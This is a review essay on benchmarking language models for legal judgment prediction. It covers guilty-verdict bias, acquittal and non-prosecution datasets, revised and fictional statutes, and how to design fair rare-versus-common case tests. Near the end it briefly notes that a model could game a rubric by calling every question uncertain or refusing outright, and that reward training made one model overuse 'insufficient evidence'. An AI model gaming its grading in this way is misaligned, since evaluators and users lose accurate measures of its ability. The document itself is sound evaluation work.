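On a random sample of these trials, a model that convicted everyone would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Macro-F1 can't reveal this failure either if "not guilty" isn't one of the possible answers. A model trained on such data learns to assign a charge to every description of facts.

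This tendency works very well for predicting the outcome of a Chinese trial. It is much less useful to a lawyer with a newly arrested client, or to someone who wants to know whether something they did was a crime.

### Turning convictions into acquittals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Guilt*, built LJPIV, the first benchmark for judgment prediction with innocent verdicts, and released it in December 2024. They used a language model to rewrite existing cases so that the defendant was no longer guilty, and people checked the results. The rewriting follows a three-step test of criminal liability used in Germany, Japan and South Korea:

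1. Offence. Does the conduct meet every element of the crime? Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake lacks the intent that theft requires.
2. Unlawfulness. Did anything justify the conduct? Self-defence can justify an injury that would otherwise be a crime.
3. Culpability. Is this person responsible for what they did? A young child or someone with a severe mental illness may not be.

A conviction requires the case to pass all three steps. Even the best specialised legal model tested had an F1 below 0.3, and Lu and colleagues report that such models found nearly all of the innocent defendants guilty. This looks more like a bias towards guilty verdicts than a gap in legal knowledge, because self-defence and insanity are among the best-known rules in criminal law. A model trained only on convictions was unlikely to answer "not guilty".

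*Beyond Guilt* reports that working through the three steps improved general models' results, and that fine-tuning on LJPIV improved them substantially. A later paper, *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), suggests that the three steps do little on their own. Jeong and Lee tried several prompts on LJPIV cases with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A useful model should convict many guilty defendants and few innocent ones.

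| Method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Three steps | 17.9% | 21.8% |
| Three steps and a list of key facts | 53.2% | 96.1% |
| The same, with a simulated defence lawyer | 10.7% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on LJPIV | 9.3% | 72.9% |

When asked a plain question, the model convicted the same share of both groups, so its verdicts gave no information about guilt. The three steps made it less likely to convict in either group but hardly better at telling the groups apart. It distinguished them much better when it also had to list who acted, what they did, to whom, and with what state of mind, and best after fine-tuning.

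### Altered cases and real acquittals

Fine-tuning works less well if the model learns to recognise the alterations instead of innocence. To check this, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 real first-instance judgments from South Korea, including 2,121 acquittals. They tested the LJPIV-fine-tuned model on these judgments and two sets of altered Chinese cases.

| Test cases | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
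|---|---|---|
| Altered, from the same source as the training cases | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| Altered, from a different source | 47.6% | 97.6% |
| Real Korean judgments | 82.9% | 49.9% |

On the real cases, the model convicted a larger share of the innocent defendants than of the guilty ones. This is worse than a simple bias toward conviction, which would have led it to convict most defendants in both groups.

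Jeong and Lee blame artificial signs of innocence in the altered cases. In one of their examples, a man quarrels with his wife, then chokes her to stop her from jumping off a building. He continues until she stops reacting, assumes she has fallen asleep and locks the door so nobody can come in and hurt her, but she dies. The story states his good intentions but makes little sense, and a court might still convict him of causing her death through negligence. In a real acquittal, a man is punched in an argument, grapples with his attacker and falls with him, and the attacker later dies of a head injury. The description gives no reason why this might not be a crime, so the reader has to notice who started the fight and how the death happened.

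The jump from 9.3% to 82.9% probably overstates the effect of artificial signs, because the country, its law and the style of the judgments also changed. Jeong and Lee gave the three steps and the list of key facts to five models without this fine-tuning. Four of them also convicted a larger share of innocent defendants in the Korean set than in the altered Chinese one. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, convicted 40.4% in the Chinese set and 59.7% in the Korean set.

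Some of the Korean case descriptions may also leave out the information that decided the case. They come from the prosecution's charges, and many of the courts acquitted for lack of proof. Suppose a charge says that the defendant took the money, and the court acquitted because a witness wasn't credible. A model that sees only the charge can't know that, so its "guilty" answer results from missing information rather than from habit or a misapplied rule.

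A study limited to Chinese law provides better evidence on the effects of training. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 charges. The descriptions in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so only one supports the charge. A model that always convicts or always acquits therefore gets exactly half of the descriptions right.

After fine-tuning on 9,181 of the pairs, the small model Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 98.9 on pairs it hadn't seen. The researchers also tested it on 270 cases from two other Chinese collections, each in four versions: the full facts, a shorter account that still supported the charge, an account without the decisive facts, and a bare accusation. The correct answer for the last two was to reject the charge.

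| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported charges accepted, first collection | Unsupported charges accepted, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 94.3% | 96.5% |

Training on altered cases made the model worse at detecting missing evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts specific to the way they built the pairs. Their own method, which makes a small edit to the model's internal numbers and penalises changes to correct convictions, lowered the rate in the second collection to 49.5%. But the edited model also rejected 13.8% of the well-supported charges, up from 3.3%.

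Prompting can counter this tendency without training. In Jeong and Lee's system, a copy of the model plays a defence lawyer who objects at each of the three steps before the model decides. On the Korean cases, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrongful convictions from 84.5% to 16.7% and its correct convictions from 90.0% to 68.7%, so the model became better at telling the groups apart. However, the system barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's rate of wrongful convictions and raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.7% to 46.4%.

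### The cases prosecutors drop

Real decisions in favour of suspects are easier to find before trial. Lu and colleagues collected published decisions by Chinese prosecutors and built PDP-Bench, a set of 4,630 cases from 2014 to 2026 covering 190 charges. The model reads about the suspect, the procedure so far, the facts and the evidence, then chooses one of four decisions:

- Prosecute.
- Drop the case because the evidence is insufficient.
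- Drop it because the law rules out liability, for example because the suspect acted in self-defence, was too young or committed the act too long ago.
- Drop it as a matter of discretion, because the suspect committed a crime but doesn't need to be punished.

The researchers removed phrases that revealed the decision, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient. They also let two legal experts add to the facts when a published account was too brief to support the decision. The experts knew what the prosecutor had decided, so their additions may have made some cases easier than the originals. Prosecutors publish far fewer of their decisions to drop cases than of their indictments, and the published decisions may not be typical.

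The table compares charge prediction on CAIL2018 with the four-way decision, using macro-F1 for both. The last three columns give the F1 for each reason to drop a case.

| Model | Charge | Decision | Insufficient evidence | No liability | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
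| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

These models were recent in May 2026, though stronger ones have appeared since. All did worse at choosing among four decisions than at choosing among about 200 charges. Lu and colleagues conclude that models have the most trouble exercising discretion and deciding whether the law excludes liability.

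The scores for dropped cases are low partly because most of the cases in PDP-Bench ended in prosecution, so even a low rate of false positives pulls precision down. On a subset with 25 cases of each decision, the F1 for cases without liability rose from 0.56 to 0.85 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.57 for GPT-5.4. Discretion remained difficult, with scores between 0.43 and 0.66.

The subset also shows how strongly the models lean toward prosecution. Judging by the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 chose to prosecute in about 93% of the cases that prosecutors took to court and 20% of those they dropped. For GPT-5.4, the figures are about 91% and 25%. These estimates are rough because the subset has only 25 prosecuted cases, but they suggest a much weaker tendency to prosecute than the legal models of 2024 had.

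The effects of two kinds of help may help explain why the models fail. When the prompt included definitions of the four decisions, Claude's F1 for cases without liability rose from 0.44 to 0.60 on the subset, so some of its errors probably came from not knowing what that category covered. More time to reason raised GPT-5.4's F1 on the same category from 0.54 to 0.78. Extra reasoning gives the model no new legal information, so it probably knew the rule but had been applying it badly. Neither kind of help worked for every model, and the definitions lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.85 to 0.74.

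Errors about discretion are harder to interpret. The law lets prosecutors waive punishment but doesn't require it, so prosecutors, like courts, can reasonably disagree about the same case. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often they do.

Training with rewards for correct decisions mostly made Qwen3-8B answer "insufficient evidence" more often, without teaching it to recognize when evidence is insufficient. Before this training, the model found 24% of the cases with insufficient evidence, and 64% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were right. After training on a set in which 55% of the cases had that outcome, it found 91% of such cases, but only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were right.

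### Changing the rule

An unusual outcome can also come from a change in the law. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict judgments adapt to revised statutes. It divided articles of law into six parts: who acts, what they do, to whom or what, under which objective conditions, in what state of mind, and with what sentence. A revision can widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these changes with the six parts gave 31 kinds of revision.

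Courts may not have ruled under a new version of an article yet, so there is often no judgment to use as the right answer. Han and colleagues solved this problem with metamorphic testing, in which testers specify how the output should change when they change the input. The examples below apply invented revisions to a simplified article that sets a prison term of up to three years for intentionally destroying a border marker.

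| Revision | Facts | Expected effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add "or moves" | The defendant moved a marker | Not guilty becomes guilty |
| Add "in wartime" | The defendant destroyed a marker in peacetime | Guilty becomes not guilty |
| Raise the sentence to between five and ten years | The defendant destroyed a marker | The prison term gets longer |
| Add "or moves" | The defendant destroyed a marker | No change |

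Under the original article, a model that applies the text and one that repeats the usual outcome for people who destroy border markers would give the same answers. Once the article changes, only the model that applies the text can get the top three rows right. A model that ignored the revision would still pass the last row, so that row can't distinguish the two. If half of the tests were like the last row, a model that ignored the revision would pass half of the tests.

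Han and colleagues tested five systems, including both older neural networks and language models. The systems did reliably well when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. The language models adapted better only to changes in the sentencing range, perhaps because a new range gives them a number to use, while a new condition requires them to check the facts again.

All the systems also did better when a revision stated a change explicitly than when it implied the change by rephrasing. For example, adding "or moves" to the border-marker article is explicit, while replacing "destroys" with "interferes with" covers moving a marker without mentioning it. Han and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, instead describes the failures as a return to outdated concepts from training. Under either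 explanation, a model given the revised article fails because it misreads the new wording or reverts to what it learned in training, not because it lacks the rule.

### Amended and invented laws

When an amendment is real, a model may not have learned the new rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 got all 20 cases on the formation of contracts right, but only 7 of 10 on when a court can order someone to carry out a contract, where India's parliament changed the law in 2018. Perplexity got 6 of those 10 right and Meta AI got 5. The errors tended to repeat courts' reasoning from before the amendment. Ten cases are very few, and the subject may be harder than the formation of contracts. The amendment was years old when the models were tested, so their training data probably covered it, but decades of earlier judgments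 may have outweighed it.

Separate questions about the law can show whether a model had learned the amendment. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compares China's Civil Code with the statutes it replaced, and tests models on the content of each version and when it applies. Under the old inheritance law, the descendants of a child who had already died could inherit in that child's place. The Civil Code extends this to the children of a dead brother or sister. Suppose a model gives a niece a share of an estate that the family divided in 2015. If it can't state what the old law provided, it is missing that rule. If it can state both versions but not when the Code took effect, it is missing the rule that decides which version governs. If it answers all of these questions correctly and still gives the niece a share, it has failed to apply rules it can state.

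Most legal benchmarks can't detect such errors. *NitiBench+* reviewed 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cited statutes in their answers, but only 10 dated every item and none graded models on which version of a statute they used. A model that correctly applied the law in force at the time of an old case could therefore lose points for not citing the current version.

*CL-bench* (2026) includes tasks in which the model reads about a fictional legal system and then decides cases under it. Unlike a revised article, a wholly fictional rule has no familiar version that the model might apply instead. A model that handles fictional rules well but fails on revised ones is probably applying the old law, while one that fails on both has trouble applying unfamiliar rules in general. The comparison works only if the two sets of rules are equally complicated, and fictional systems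 can run to many pages.

Better prompting may not help much with that second problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench, whose 1,899 tasks also cover subjects such as finance and games. The methods did only slightly better than giving the model the whole text.

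## What a fair comparison of rare and common cases requires

Models usually do worse on unusual cases than on ordinary ones, however experimenters define "unusual". The reason is much less clear. A better experiment would match rare cases with common ones, give the same cases to lawyers, and include more rare cases than most tests have so far.

### Seven experiments side by side

The table lists seven experiments that compare rarer cases with more familiar ones. The second row is Liu and colleagues' test on charges that the usual 100-case cutoff removes from CAIL2018.

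| Experiment | What is rare | Rare items | Compared with | Correct answer | Marked by | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareCases | Cause of action or charge | 120 cases | SimuCourt trials | Court's ruling | Program, GPT-4o, law students | 2023–24 |
| Rare charges | Charge with at most 100 cases | 72 charges, about 2,700 cases | More frequent charges | Court's charge | Program | Up to 2024, mostly trained classifiers |
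| GLARE | Charge with under 100 cases, or easily confused | Not stated | Full tests of 1,000 and 834 cases | Court's charge | Program | 2024–25 |
| US decisions | Little-known decision | 5,000 Supreme Court decisions, ranked by prominence | Famous decisions of the same court | Database record, or consistency of two answers | Program, GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Three cities | Law of a place with less text about it (presumed) | 100 problems per city | Same problems in Los Angeles | Text of the cited law | Two lawyers | Late 2024 |
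| LJPIV | Innocent defendant | About 570 altered cases | About 570 guilty defendants | Verdict the alteration should produce | Program | 2023–24 |
| PDP-Bench | Decision not to prosecute | A minority of 4,630 cases | Prosecuted cases, CAIL2018 charges | Prosecutor's decision | Program | 2025–26 |

Scores were generally lower on the rarer side in all seven. Dahl and colleagues found a small exception in the results for district courts, and Yang and colleagues found one in a single system's accuracy on difficult charges.

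The sizes of the gaps can't be compared or meaningfully averaged, though, because they measure different mistakes on different scales. GPT-4's F1 for civil rulings was 29 points lower on RareCases, BERT's accuracy was 39 points lower on rare charges, and the hallucination rate was 16 points higher in Sydney than in Los Angeles. The widest gap was on LJPIV, where the Chinese legal model DISC-LawLLM named the right charge for 61% of the guilty defendants and recognised none of the innocent ones, according to *Beyond Guilt*.

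The definitions also conflict. If a man injures an attacker in self-defence, his case counts as rare in LJPIV because the right verdict is innocent. It would count as common by the method behind RareCases, since courts often try people for intentional injury.

Lu and colleagues tested the newest models in the table, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prosecutors' decisions. None of the seven experiments included the models that lead LegalBench, such as Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so they don't measure the gap between common and rare cases for today's best models.

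### Three explanations for a gap

A model may do worse on rare cases because it never learned the law that governs them, because it reasons less well about unfamiliar facts, or because the cases are harder for anyone. The cause matters because a search tool can supply missing law but can't do much about poor reasoning. If lawyers struggle with the cases just as much, the model may have no special weakness.

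The clearest examples of missing knowledge come from new law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on amendments passed after their training ended. Without access to sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, so the 40% is weak evidence that it knew the new law. The models rarely declined to answer and mostly applied the old provisions with confidence.

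With older law, testers can give the model the governing rule and measure how much the gap between rare and common cases shrinks. They have to do this for the common cases too, because the model might improve equally on both. They should leave out past rulings, because the model could copy an outcome from them.

Giving a model only the article that applies also shows it which article to use. With the whole chapter, the model would have to find the article itself. A model that does well with the single article but badly with the chapter has trouble finding the rule, even when the supplied text contains it.

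A result from *BLT* (2023), which tested models on basic work with legal text, is a reason for caution about this test. In one task, models had to return a provision from a statute that the researchers had slightly amended. In 17 of 1,000 attempts, Claude 2.1 returned the provision without the amendment, presumably from memory. The model is old and the rate is low, but applying a passage is much harder than copying it, so the error may be more common when models have to apply the law. Asking the model to quote the words it relied on would show whether it had used the text supplied.

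Adding text to a prompt can also lower a model's score. In Lu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek did worse when the prompt defined the four possible decisions. A tester who saw only that result might conclude that the definitions gave the model no new information, but the longer prompt may have made it more prone to error.

### Changing only the facts

To test reasoning, the law should stay the same and the facts should change. There are two useful ways to change them.

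One way to make a fair comparison is to replace an ordinary detail with a strange one that makes no legal difference. Suppose a rule makes farmers liable for any livestock that escapes onto a road. A driver who hits an escaped cow then has the same claim as one who hits an escaped ostrich. If a model is given the rule and still does worse on the ostrich case, the unfamiliar facts are the cause.

The other is to change a detail that decides the case. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a civil case in a US federal court and wants to appeal. The usual deadline is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. Changing the opponent from a private company to the Department of Veterans Affairs doubles the time to appeal. A model that has both rules in the prompt and still answers "30 days" to both versions is repeating the usual answer.

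Someone has to check that each change to a case has the legal effect it should. In one of the cases behind LJPIV, felling trees becomes a crime at 10 cubic metres, and a language model correctly made the defendant innocent by lowering the amount to 3. But the model also wrongly treated a broken bone as a minor injury. Five annotators needed five rounds of checks and corrections before they stopped finding problems in their samples.

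### Giving the cases to lawyers

Without a human baseline, people have to guess how hard a test is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The best model scored 74% on the multiple-choice part with a search system. The examiners were disappointed, and there was speculation that a person with all the legislation to hand would have got everything right. That may be right, but nobody tested it by giving a person the exam under those conditions.

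For rare cases, it matters which lawyers a model is compared with. A specialist in shipping law has seen cargo disputes before, so her results show what is possible with experience. A general lawyer with a statute book is closer to a model that has the law but few examples. It would be best to test both, give everyone the same materials, and record how long they take.

Here is how the results might look, with invented percentages of correct answers:

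| Who answers | Common cases | Rare cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from memory | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Model with the law supplied | 92 | 77 | 15 |
| General lawyers with the same law | 95 | 85 | 10 |

Supplying the law reduces the 25-point gap by 10 points, so missing knowledge probably accounts for about that much. The lawyers also have a 10-point gap, which suggests that the rare cases are harder for anyone. Weaker reasoning could explain the remaining 5 points, and changing only the facts would show whether it does.

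This division is approximate. Lawyers may also reason worse about unfamiliar facts, in which case some of their 10 points should be attributed to reasoning. Scores near 100% also leave little room for improvement, so supplying the law can look less useful on common cases than it is.

### Matching the cases

Before any of this, the two groups of cases have to be alike in everything except rarity, or as near to it as researchers can manage. A workable procedure would be:

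1. Choose how to count rarity and fix the frequency bands in advance, for example fewer than 10 published judgments a year, 10 to 1,000, and more than 1,000.
2. Draw rare cases at random from the lowest band.
3. Pair each with a common case from the same branch of law that is alike in number of issues, length, date and procedural stage.
4. Mix the pairs together and give them to the models and the lawyers.
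5. Have two people mark each answer without knowing who or what wrote it, or which band the case came from.
6. Publish the number of cases, the models' scores, the lawyers' scores and the markers' disagreements for each band.

Each feature in the third step can create a gap in scores even if rarity has no effect. In the SimuCourt results in *ASP2LJ*, for example, GPT-4's F1 for civil and administrative rulings was 0.48 on trials and 0.74 on appeals, so comparing rare trials with common appeals could produce a 26-point gap from the procedural stage alone. The date of a case matters because the case may be in the model's training data and because the law may have changed since it was decided.

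A lawyer should count the issues in each case by hand. The number of cited articles is a poor substitute because a court may cite four articles on costs and interest after deciding a single question.

Complete blinding is impossible because a marker who reads about an ostrich will guess that the case is unusual. Hiding who wrote each answer is easier and probably more important, especially when the markers have opinions about AI.

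Matching can also make the common-case score unrepresentative. If rare disputes tend to involve many issues, the common disputes matched to them will be unusually complicated, and the score will be lower than a typical user would see. Researchers should therefore add a random sample of common cases. The matched pairs would measure the effect of unfamiliarity, while comparing the rare cases with the random sample would show how much worse the service is for people with rare problems.

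Curran and colleagues achieved a closer match by asking about the same 100 problems in all three cities. That is possible only when the place makes a case rare, because the problem itself can then stay the same. A dispute over a cargo handling contract is rare because of its subject, so no loan dispute can match it in the same way.

### How many cases

Suppose that a model truly gets 90% of common cases and 80% of rare ones right. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of cases they need in each group is roughly

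n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. So the test needs about 200 rare cases and 200 common ones. The requirement depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True accuracy, common and rare | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

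Each RareCases band has 40 cases if the team split them evenly. With two groups of that size, a test would reliably detect a fall from 90% accuracy only if accuracy dropped to about 65% or lower. Ten cases are nearly useless for this. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, GPT-5.2 got 7 out of 10 right on amended contract law, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

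The cases also have to be independent. In some experiments, Lu and colleagues ran each model eight times on the same 100 cases, giving 800 answers. Repeating the runs reduces noise from a model's own variability, but if a case is too hard for the model, all eight answers will usually be wrong. If answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.8, the 800 answers carry about as much information as 121 independent ones.

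Pairing can lower the requirement. When two matched cases tend to be easy or hard together, comparing them removes some of the noise. If r is the correlation between the results within a pair, the number of pairs is roughly

7.84 × (0.25 − 2 × r × 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.01

Here 0.3 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of right-or-wrong results at 90% and 80% accuracy. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of pairs needed from 196 to 102, while a correlation of 0.2 reduces it only to 158. Two disputes of the same length can still be very different, so it is safer to assume the lower correlation.

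The correlation should be much higher when the same case appears twice, for example with and without the statute. But the effects may be smaller. A test has to detect a 5-point change to show that supplying the law narrows a 10-point gap to 5 points, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

The rarest categories will never contain 200 cases each. If a kind of dispute produces one published judgment every four years, waiting won't help, and going back several decades brings in repealed law and judgments that the models may have memorised. Pooling many rare categories supports a conclusion about rare cases as a group, but not about any one category, such as cargo handling disputes.

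Pooling one case from each of 200 categories is better than pooling 20 from each of ten. Cases in the same category often depend on the same article, and a model that has not learned the article may get all 20 wrong. If a category has only eight usable cases, publishing the eight answers with the lawyers' comments would be more informative than reporting a percentage.

### Wrong labels and lenient markers

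A well-matched test can still fail if its labels are wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked the labels in two earlier datasets of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one test set, 1,024 cases were labelled "no violation", but the court had reached that finding in only 382 of them. Nearly all the others were complaints found wholly or partly inadmissible, meaning that they hadn't met the requirements for a decision on the merits.

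Rare labels are especially prone to this kind of error. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 common cases and 100 rare ones, and a program mislabels 1% of the common cases as rare. The group labeled rare then contains 100 rare cases and 100 common ones, even though 99% of all the labels are correct. A lawyer needs to read every case in that group, which is feasible because the group is small.

Markers are the other weak point. In the written part of the Polish exam, each model drafted a judgment. The official committee and GPT-4o marked the three drafts out of 100. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

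| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave each of the three draft judgments 0 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Karp and colleagues tested only three drafts on one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the committee members admitted that the drafts had at first looked convincing to them too.

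Breaking the marking into small, specific questions may help. "Does the answer say that the agency's involvement extends the deadline to 60 days?" leaves a marker much less freedom than "Is the legal reasoning sound?" *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to Chinese legal practice, with 850 test questions and about 12,500 points to check, roughly 15 per question. A language model aligned with experts' judgments marked the answers.

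Experts have to write these points, and in their survey of legal evaluation, Hu and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to large tests. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that preparing and reviewing 250 questions in a narrow field would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. At that rate, 200 rare and 200 common cases would take 200 to 400 hours, not counting the time of the lawyers who take the test. The total would probably be higher because rare cases come from many fields.

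A cheaper arrangement is to have a language model mark every answer and lawyers re-mark a random sample from each frequency band. Each band needs its own sample because a single agreement rate for the whole test could look high even if the model agreed with the lawyers on 95% of common cases and only 75% of rare ones.

### Questions without a settled answer

Some rare cases have no settled answer, so a model that disagrees with the court isn't necessarily wrong.

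To identify these cases, several lawyers can answer each question independently before seeing the ruling. They should discuss any disagreements, because one of them may have misread a fact or the instructions may be vague. In Namazov and colleagues' study, four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions and repeatedly revised their guidelines until they were satisfied with what it meant for a passage to "support" a finding. If lawyers still disagree after discussion, testers should record the disagreement instead of treating the majority answer as correct.

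Taranukhin and Shwartz propose an "unsettled" label for claims on which authorities conflict or no controlling authority exists. A model would gain credit for pointing out a conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law. It could still argue for a position that would probably lose in court, as long as it described the current law accurately, presented that position as an argument and didn't hide contrary authority.

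The case of the trustee who gives property away shows how this could work. If the recipient has used the property as security for a loan and no court has ruled on that situation, a marker could give one point for each of these:

- stating the existing rule correctly
- noticing that the loan might distinguish the new case
- giving the best argument for the beneficiary
- giving the best argument for the recipient
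- saying that the question is open

A model would not earn a point for either conclusion alone. It could exploit such a scheme by calling every question uncertain, so the test has to include settled questions and penalise unnecessary doubt. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise count a blanket refusal as a failure when the model could have answered in part.

Testers can also ask the model for a probability, such as the chance that the beneficiary wins. The Brier score is the square of the difference between that probability and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. Suppose that beneficiaries win 60% of such cases. A model that always gives 60% will average 0.24, and one that always gives 95% will average 0.36. Both predict a win every time, so their accuracy is the same, but the second is badly overconfident. Testers would need about 60 cases to show the difference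 reliably, which for questions this unusual probably means pooling cases from many areas of law.
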